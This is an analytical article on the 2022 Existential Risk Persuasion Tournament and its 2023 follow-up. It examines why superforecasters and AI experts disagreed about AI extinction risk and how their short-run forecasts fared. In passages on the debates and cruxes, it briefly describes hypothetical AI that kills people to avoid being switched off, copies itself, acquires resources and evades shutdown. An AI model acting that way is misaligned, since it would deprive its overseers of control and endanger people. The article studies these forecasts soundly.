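# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: why superforecasters and experts disagreed about AI extinction risk

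## What was the tournament, and what did each group forecast?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest about threats to the survival of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-run questions. The others were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

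The term "superforecaster" comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project entered government-funded tournaments in which ordinary volunteers answered questions about world events, such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in some country. Superforecasters are the people who stayed accurate over a year or two. Extinction by 2100 is a very different question, and Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy carries over to technical fields, long horizons or events without precedent.

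The idea for the tournament dates from 2021. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, described its origins in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century and a one in ten chance of such a catastrophe from AI. People often cited these numbers, though they were one person's judgment across half a dozen fields. After COVID-19 began, some people said they had predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what experts expected, but found only a quick conference poll, a few think-tank reports and similar fragments. Even the definitions of AI risk varied, from people finding AI annoying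 to everyone dying.

The organizers wanted a set of reference forecasts, so that someone in a policy debate could at least say "I am more worried than these people" and explain why. Economists have had similar forecasts for inflation since the 1960s. The organizers also had a scientific motive. Most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions where the right answer lies between 20% and 80%, and almost nobody had studied how to ask about very small probabilities.

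### Who took part

FRI recruited experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts sorted them by publications and work history, with a third to settle disagreements, and FRI offered places to those with the most expertise. It chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

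The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Bridget Williams gives these numbers in a post written with FRI, but Hadshar's FRI posts in the same series reverse them. Williams's numbers are right, because the breakdown by field adds up to 80 experts. Hadshar's own table also shows 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI extinction, but there would be only 80 if the numbers were reversed.

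About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard AI as one of the gravest threats. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. These differences don't make the experts wrong. But the 3% is the median forecast of 29 people who volunteered for a months-long project on existential risk, and people who thought the subject silly were unlikely to apply, so it would be a mistake to read it as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

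FRI also put some of the questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly British and American, who did not take part in the debates.

### Four stages, and how to pay for a forecast about 2100

Every participant had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe separately for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and some answered all of them.

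In the first stage, participants forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with each other, and experts in teams with experts from all the fields, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged these into mixed teams. In the last, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing at every stage and produced some five million words in total, but the median forecasts changed very little.

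Persuasion was part of the plan from the start. FRI's recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who would write explanations that changed other people's minds in the right direction. FRI offered prizes for good explanations, and it was testing whether writing persuasive ones, together with skill at predicting other participants, might be an early sign of a reliable long-range forecaster.

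A tournament can wait to pay accurate forecasters on a question about 2024, but not on one about 2100, and if the outcome is extinction, there will be no one left to pay. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written a few months earlier, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. So for dates after 2030, FRI asked participants for their own forecast and for a prediction of what the other experts and superforecasters would say. FRI calls skill at the second task "intersubjective accuracy" and the rule for paying for it "reciprocal scoring".

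A participant might believe the risk is 1% and expect medians of 0.5% among superforecasters and 5% among experts. The 1% forecast can't earn a reward for decades, but FRI can check the other two figures as soon as the tournament closes. The hope is that people asked to predict a careful group's forecasts will work through the same evidence as the group, which is also how to make a good forecast. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who predict others' forecasts well are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody yet knows whether this holds for long-range ones. The rule also rewards participants for predicting the group's views even if the group is wrong.

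### The medians for 2100

Karger's team spent about six months on definitions. In the XPT, extinction includes any fall in the world's population below 5,000. A catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of people within five years, which in 2022 meant about 800 million deaths. Neither definition covers a future in which most people survive but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs. Ord's term "existential catastrophe" does, and his estimates run to 2120, so his one-in-ten estimate for AI is not directly comparable with the figures below.

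| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, all causes | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | about 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The all-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) and include experts from every field. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that risk. The all-cause and AI figures are easy to confuse. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger correctly gives the forecasts for AI extinction as 3% and 0.38%, but later recalls them as 6% and 1%, which are the forecasts for extinction from any cause.

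FRI asked about total risk as a separate question, and the rows don't add up to that total. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes sum to less than 0.5%, while their median for total risk was 1%. Medians of separate questions need not sum to the median for the total, and some forecasters presumably allowed for unlisted dangers.

The row for natural causes, which covers asteroids, eruptions and other things outside human control, is the exception. Here the two groups practically agreed, at about one chance in 25,000. This counts against a possibility Karger had wondered about beforehand, that experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly. Experts gave numbers as tiny as the superforecasters' when they had a geological record that more or less supplies the answer. But the agreement does not show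 that either group can produce a good small number without such a record, and there is none for AI.

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed partly about how soon AI might cause extinction, and their forecasts differed by a larger factor for earlier dates. Superforecasters put the probability of AI extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, while AI experts put it at 0.02%, which is 200 times as high. For extinction by 2050, the forecasts were 0.03% and 1.1%, a factor of nearly 40. By 2100, the factor was eight.

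### What they argued about

FRI had analysts read and summarise the debates, so what follows is a summary of their summaries, as Karger warns. Hadshar gives the fullest account.

Participants argued a good deal about how fast AI would progress. Those who gave high estimates pointed to language models and image generators that had surprised nearly everyone, and to scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Those who gave low estimates doubted that the pattern would last. They thought new breakthroughs might be necessary, or that regulation and limits on data would slow progress, and they noted that people had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for about 75 years. The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

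They also disagreed about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its engineers intend. The optimists said safety research was growing and AI systems could help with it. Their opponents replied that safety research was falling behind AI development, and that if progress came suddenly, there might be only a few attempts to get alignment right.

The two sides also disagreed about whether people would put a dangerous AI system in charge of something important. Sceptics expected people to see the risk and hold back, or governments to make them do so. The worried side expected that if a system could run a power grid or an army more efficiently than people, it would end up running it.

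Participants also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everybody. Some listed possible means, including engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI would need to succeed only once. It might kill people to keep them from switching it off, or by using up resources they need to live. Others argued that some people would probably survive. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting them down. This is a serious point because the tournament counted an event as extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

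However, it explains little of the gap. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast suggests, roughly, that superforecasters thought somewhat under a fifth of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, and AI experts about a quarter. Those fractions are fairly close, so the groups disagreed mostly about how likely AI was to kill 10% of humanity in the first place.

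A survey that FRI ran just after the tournament allows a similar check on the argument about pace. It asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative, exists by 2070. With this assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the headline ones because only some participants answered. The experts' median was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. The comparison is imperfect because the survey question did not require AI to be the cause of extinction. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once such systems exist.

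### When advanced AI arrives, and what it does to the economy

The tournament also asked for the date of the first "advanced AI", a single system able to do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to catch it out
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play

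Hadshar's companion post on timelines reports a median forecast of 2060 from the superforecasters and 2046 from the AI experts. Both groups were very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2100 for the experts. The experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters by 2050.

Karger sees a surprising amount of agreement in these answers, because both groups expected AI to become very capable within a few decades and differed about what would follow. That reading seems right but incomplete. FRI later scored the short-run questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. But the tournament's definition of "advanced AI" was fairly modest. In the survey afterwards,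 the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, and the median AI expert gave 20%. Most participants evidently thought AI could pass all four tests without changing the world much.

The forecasts of economic growth seem to show this difference most clearly. Participants estimated the probability that world output, which normally grows by around 3% a year, would in some year before 2100 exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. AI experts put it at 25% and superforecasters at 2.75%. Karger calls this one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions and suspects that it is close to the root of the disagreement about risk. The superforecasters expected new AI abilities to spread through the economy slowly and under regulation.

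The 25% figure warrants caution because it is the median of only five people's forecasts. When FRI asked 23 AI experts the same question in the survey after the tournament, their median was 5%, compared with 3% for the superforecasters, so the large gap between the groups had nearly disappeared.

The survey answers are also inconsistent. Another question asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as this same event, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The same number of AI experts answered, and they gave it a 15% chance, which is higher than their forecast for 2100. An event cannot be more likely to happen by 2070 than by 2100, so either the respondents did not connect the two questions or the label "transformative AI" led them to give higher answers. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, which may have made people careless. In any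 case, the growth forecasts are weak evidence about why the groups disagreed about extinction.

### What outside reviewers made of the design

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research papers, had two anonymous evaluators assess FRI's paper. It released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* in the summer of 2024, and later asked Anthropic's language model Claude to compare the evaluators' suggestions with the revised paper. The result, *Deep Analysis*, quotes fragments of the criticisms without attributing them to either evaluator. Nobody has verified it, so it is useful for little more than identifying the topics the evaluators criticised.

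The evaluators apparently also had statistical complaints: that FRI's confidence intervals failed to capture the real uncertainty, that its way of combining forecasts was unsuitable, and that it should have done more formal inference. The intervals show how precisely FRI estimated the median opinion of superforecasters, not how sure any of them was or how accurate they were. That is why the interval for total extinction risk can look far too precise for a forecast about 2100, with an upper end only about twice the lower end. FRI combined forecasts by taking the median, which treats an AI expert who says 4% the same as one who says 90%, because both are above the middle. This keeps a few extreme forecasts from distorting the result, but it also discards the information that some people were very frightened.

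The evaluation also criticised the lack of training for participants and questioned the wording of the questions, the choice of experts and the decision to show people earlier forecasts before they gave their own. The background material on AI extinction listed seven previous estimates, four of them exactly 5%. A participant with no firm view might well have been swayed towards that figure. It would be hard to tell from the results whether this happened, because many of the experts had seen such estimates long before they signed up.

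According to *Deep Analysis*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues' *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the peer-reviewed version, adds a comparison with the Delphi method, an older technique in which experts revise their forecasts anonymously over several rounds. The XPT borrowed the rounds but kept participants anonymous only in the first stage. The statistics changed little from the earlier version.

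The evaluation also raised the problem of dropouts. Only 111 of the 169 participants completed all four stages, 72 of them superforecasters and 39 experts. One in five superforecasters and half of the experts dropped out. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is based on 88 people, so it must include the last forecasts of some who left early. The same is probably true of the AI experts' median of 3%, which is based on 29 of the 32 AI experts. It would be odd if almost all of them had stayed when half of the experts overall left.

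## Why did four months of argument change so few minds?

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Morris (2023) writes that FRI's researchers expected debate to bring the two groups closer together, as forecasters took on one another's arguments and eventually reached similar probabilities. This mostly didn't happen on AI extinction.

In the first stage, when everyone forecast alone, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5%, and the AI experts' was 6%. By the last stage, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. The ratio is probably the better measure of persuasion, because evidence strong enough to move someone from 0.5% to 3% would move someone else from 6% to about 28%.

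Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts. If persuasion caused the narrowing, it worked only on the experts.

Karger is wary of reading even that much into the narrowing. He told Rodriguez and Harris that it is statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but people who debate in teams for months don't make independent forecasts. The experts may also have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time. And he calls the dropouts a big problem for measuring changes of mind, because many more experts than superforecasters left early.

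Karger does not say whether the 6% and the 3% come from the same people. This matters because a median can fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose seven experts forecast 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Their median is 6%, but if the two most worried leave, the median of the other five is 3%. An effect this large is unlikely in the XPT, because the final median covers almost all the AI experts. But if it includes the last forecasts of people who quit, later debate could not have changed those forecasts, and the experts will look more stubborn than they were. Karger agrees that the dropouts may hide some updating, though he suspects that the people who left wouldn't have moved much.

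### How much should the other side's opinion count?

The lack of movement looks odd if the participants were good Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a probability for a claim, called a prior, and revises it according to how much more likely new evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that Bayesians with identical priors can't disagree if their current probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. An equally rational person's different probability is itself evidence, so both people should keep adjusting until their probabilities match. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* applies this result to group decisions.

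XPT participants could see each other's forecasts and reasons, but they surely didn't have identical priors, and it is easy to underestimate how much they would have had to change their minds. The superforecasters' 0.38% means odds of about 1 to 262, while the experts' 3% means odds of about 1 to 32. To move from 0.38% to 3%, a superforecaster must find the experts' evidence about eight times as likely in a world where AI will cause extinction as in a world where it won't.

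A superforecaster could treat the experts' worry itself as evidence. They might think that AI experts would be this worried in 90% of worlds heading for extinction, but also in 45% of safe ones, because people who choose to work on a danger tend to find it alarming. The worry is then only twice as likely in the doomed worlds, so the forecast should rise from 0.38% to about 0.76%. To get to 3%, the superforecaster would have to believe that experts would be this worried in only 11% of safe worlds. A superforecaster who thinks this level of worry is equally likely in both kinds of world shouldn't change their forecast at all.

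Karger saw exchanges in which, roughly, an expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that the book was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two kept arguing without making progress. Neither was necessarily irrational, but they disagreed about what should count as evidence, and trading more opinions couldn't resolve that disagreement.

### Was it the format?

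Several participants blamed the tournament's format. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said they had never had a really productive exchange of views in a comment thread and had kept wanting to set up calls. Another recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and then usually waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Their team had a dozen members, mostly anonymous, and they thought three to five would have worked better. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn.

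Some participants also arrived unprepared to argue. Peter McCluskey, who wrote about the tournament on the forum LessWrong, had spent so much time there that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI progress was hype, and he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone on the expert side with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting from outside the tournament, doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for newcomers to absorb the arguments about AI.

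Karger accepts much of this criticism. He read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. The complaints show that the XPT was a poor test of persuasion, but a better one might still not have brought the groups together.

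### Were people looking for confirmation?

Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 journal article that participants were "boundedly rational", meaning that they had limited time and attention and tended to look for evidence that supported what they already thought. The risk of embarrassment keeps this habit in check when people make forecasts about next year, but a forecast about 2100 won't be tested for decades.

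They support this with two findings about the participants most worried about AI. These people gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

The first finding is weak evidence, because honest forecasters with different models of the world would produce the same pattern even if none of them were hiding from feedback. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, and one person expects it to grow by 10 a year while another expects it to grow by 10% a year. After two years, they expect 120 and 121. After 78 years, the time from 2022 to 2100, they expect 880 and about 169,000. Karger makes much the same point in the interview, saying that near the start of a curve it is very hard to tell whether it is flat or exponential. When his team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third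 least worried, their median forecasts on short-run questions hardly differed.

Unusual models of AI don't explain as well why people overestimated how many others agreed with them. A person can have an unusual model and still know that it is unusual, and the tournament paid people for knowing it. But the mistake doesn't have to come from a wish for confirmation either. McCluskey's account suggests that he made it because he had been talking mainly to people who agreed with him.

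It is also odd to use the lack of feedback to explain only why the worried side kept its beliefs. A superforecaster who says 0.38% is just as safe from embarrassment before 2100 as an expert who says 30%.

### The 2023 rematch

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a better format. The new project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which FRI published in March 2024.

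FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom it expected to forecast more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism recommended most of the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants had one-on-one video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also had a reading list and could question AI risk specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind.

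The question was slightly broader than in the XPT. It covered "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had told them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast only to correct a typo. Most participants therefore changed their forecasts, but hardly any switched sides. This may be normal for such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations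 about whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported updating, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

FRI considered four possible reasons for the disagreement:

- the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments or had not understood them
- they expected different things to happen by 2030
- they expected different things to happen in the longer run
- they had different worldviews, going well beyond AI

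Karger thinks the project counts against the explanations based on poor engagement and on events before 2030, and supports the other two.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. The concerned participants knew the sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, many things would have to go wrong in a row, and the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be difficult and why competition might make companies careless.

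In the interview, Karger says he thinks we can reject the idea that poor engagement explains the disagreement, though he adds that readers may differ. The wording in the written report, "moderate evidence" against that idea, is more careful. This caution seems right, because listing someone's three best arguments is a fairly easy test, and FRI itself judged whether the lists matched. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Morris says FRI wants to use a harder test in future, requiring each side to show that it fully understands an argument before answering it.

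The choice of participants is another weakness. All the sceptics had already taken part in the XPT and given estimates below 1%, and FRI picked the concerned group for being very worried, so the other side's arguments were unlikely to persuade either group. But the project addresses most of the complaints about format. If slow comment threads and large anonymous teams had been the main obstacle, video calls and moderators should have made a bigger difference.

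### Could events before 2030 settle it?

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for "cruxes", short-run questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-run risk. FRI collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be "yes" and how likely they would consider an existential catastrophe if it were.

The question that most narrowed the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

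FRI works through the best question for a typical pair, a sceptic it calls Blake and a concerned participant it calls Yael. Blake starts at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the answer is yes, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so the gap grows to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael comes down to 19.4% and the gap shrinks to about 19. FRI combines their views into a 22% chance of a yes. Using a logarithmic measure of disagreement, it expects the gap to shrink by 1.22 points on average, while a plain weighted average gives about one point. So even this question would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement on average, mainly because Yael's estimate would fall if the answer were no.

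This result disappointed Karger most, but arithmetic explains some of it. A sceptic at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, expect more than a 10% chance of later going above 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts would then be higher than their current one. Sceptics this confident will always expect to learn little, but an unlikely event could still change their forecasts a lot. The median sceptic gave the METR question only a 1% chance of resolving yes, but would have raised their forecast tenfold, to 1%, if it had.

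FRI also asked about each question separately, but several surprises in the same direction might change minds much more than any one of them. It could hardly have asked about every combination of answers, since thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion. Karger knows of no good data on whether people can predict how they will react to new information. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than his: no single question that FRI tried would be expected to close much of the gap by 2030.

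Each group's most informative question was about people on its own side. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, because the sceptics thought the researchers were about equally likely to halve their estimates whether or not AI was going to destroy humanity. The sceptics' top question was whether the median XPT superforecaster's estimate of the risk of AI extinction would reach 5% by 2030.

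### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups were surprisingly close on some long-run questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that "powerful AI", able to outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, would exist by 2100. The median concerned participant gave 88%. FRI also asked how likely AI was to cause a bad outcome within 1,000 years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a large fall in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

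They disagreed about when these outcomes would come:

| Median chance of a bad outcome from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |

Karger takes this to mean that both groups think AI is dangerous and differ mainly about how soon. That is partly true, but the agreement also depends on counting milder disasters as well as extinction. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, and the other's was 12%, 600 times as high.

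The agreement about powerful AI may also be partly verbal. When FRI asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. It is strange to expect machines to beat people at nearly all mental work by 2100 but not to displace them for another 350 years. The sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need humans, that robots would lag behind, and that society might decide not to use such systems widely. FRI's summary lists this gap among the questions for further research.

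FRI is right that the groups had different long-term expectations, but this mostly shows where they disagree. It doesn't explain why one group expects a slow and manageable transition while the other expects a fast and possibly fatal one.

### Different starting points

FRI attributes the lasting disagreement to the groups' different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They wanted evidence of AI systems actually doing dangerous things. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and expected something similar if AI became much more capable than people.

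I find this the most plausible of the four explanations, but FRI has the least data for it.

The worldview explanation rests on FRI's reading of the discussions, and "worldview" can easily become a label for whatever the other explanations don't cover. The XPT forecasts give it some independent support, because participants who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. An opinion about AI alone wouldn't produce that pattern, unless participants thought AI would make the other dangers worse.

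Personality could also play a part. One commenter on the XPT announcement suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an odd project were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI might kill everyone. In the 2023 project, FRI noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met their deadlines more often, but it did not give either group a personality test.

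Karger would like to ask both sides how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If the people who worry about AI also think humanity barely survived, and the sceptics think it was never in much danger, their disagreement began before the arguments about AI, so those arguments are unlikely to end it.

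## Do later results show which group to believe?

The superforecasters and experts did not settle who was right by arguing, but some of the tournament's questions could be answered within a few years. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 had answers (FRI presumably counts each date as a separate question). These questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. If one group had forecast them much better than the other, that would be some reason to trust its estimate of extinction risk.

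Later results do not favor either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field.

FRI had set aside money for bonuses under a "proper scoring rule", which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they really believe. One common rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so someone who gave 20% to an event that happened gets a penalty of 0.64, and someone who gave it 60% gets 0.16. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. A standard deviation measures how widely forecasters' scores vary, and 0.18 is roughly the gap between the median forecaster and one who beats 57% of the field.

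The public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, about where the bottom 3% of participants would be. So XPT participants were unusually good forecasters, whichever group they belonged to.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

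Taking medians improved accuracy, which is encouraging because 0.38% and 3% are also medians. But a median only removes errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low, so a mistake that nearly everyone makes remains. The success of "no change" isn't reassuring either, because an algorithm that always predicts no catastrophe is right every time until the first one happens.

### The AI questions

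Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems for school students) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
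| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Across the four results, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%.

This looks like strong evidence for the experts. If the four results were independent, the product of the multiples in the last column would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Someone who had trusted both groups equally should then be 98% confident in that view.

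But the results were not independent. One surge in language models drove all four, so anyone who failed to foresee it would get every question wrong. If the four results count as only one, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1, the typical multiple in the table, and someone who started at 50% should rise only to about 75%. The right figure lies between these extremes, probably nearer the low end.

The climate questions are another reason for caution, because both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

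In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were less wrong than the superforecasters' on AI but more wrong on climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI partly because of a general tendency among specialists to expect their field to move quickly, which makes their forecasts more accurate when it does.

### From benchmarks to extinction

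FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. It found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

Before FRI scored the questions, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it was "completely wishful thinking" to suppose two years would show who was right. He did think the experts might do better on AI. For example, they expected the largest AI training run by 2024 to cost about $65 million, while superforecasters expected $35 million. He thought both figures would be too low. But his impression was that even among the experts, people who disagreed about such costs didn't disagree much about the risk.

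FRI found that the scores so far don't show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. The near-zero correlation doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging extinction risk, because a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. There were only 38 questions, most participants probably did well on the unlikely events, and luck must explain a good deal of each person's score.

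Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting what harm it will cause. A superforecaster might have badly underestimated the MATH scores and still be right that governments will restrict dangerous systems, or that an AI would struggle to kill everyone. In FRI's survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070.

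The AI results should still worry superforecasters somewhat. If they gave a low estimate of extinction risk partly because they expected slow progress, that part of their reasoning now looks weaker, and they should probably raise the estimate, with the 1% as a rough guide to how far.

### Have superforecasters caught up with AI since?

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ran a separate series of benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters at first greatly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, machine learning researchers' stated probabilities better matched how often things happened, but superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

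Forecasters seem to have kept underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. Experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Many of the forecasts came from a newer FRI panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

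Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Experts have made large forecasting errors too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median forecast was that AI would not solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, which would be about 28 years early, though formal validation could take several years. The surveyed researchers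 are a broader group than the XPT's AI experts.

Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This fits the superforecasters' view that new abilities would spread slowly, but it does little to show which group to believe, because most of the experts apparently expected no large effects either.

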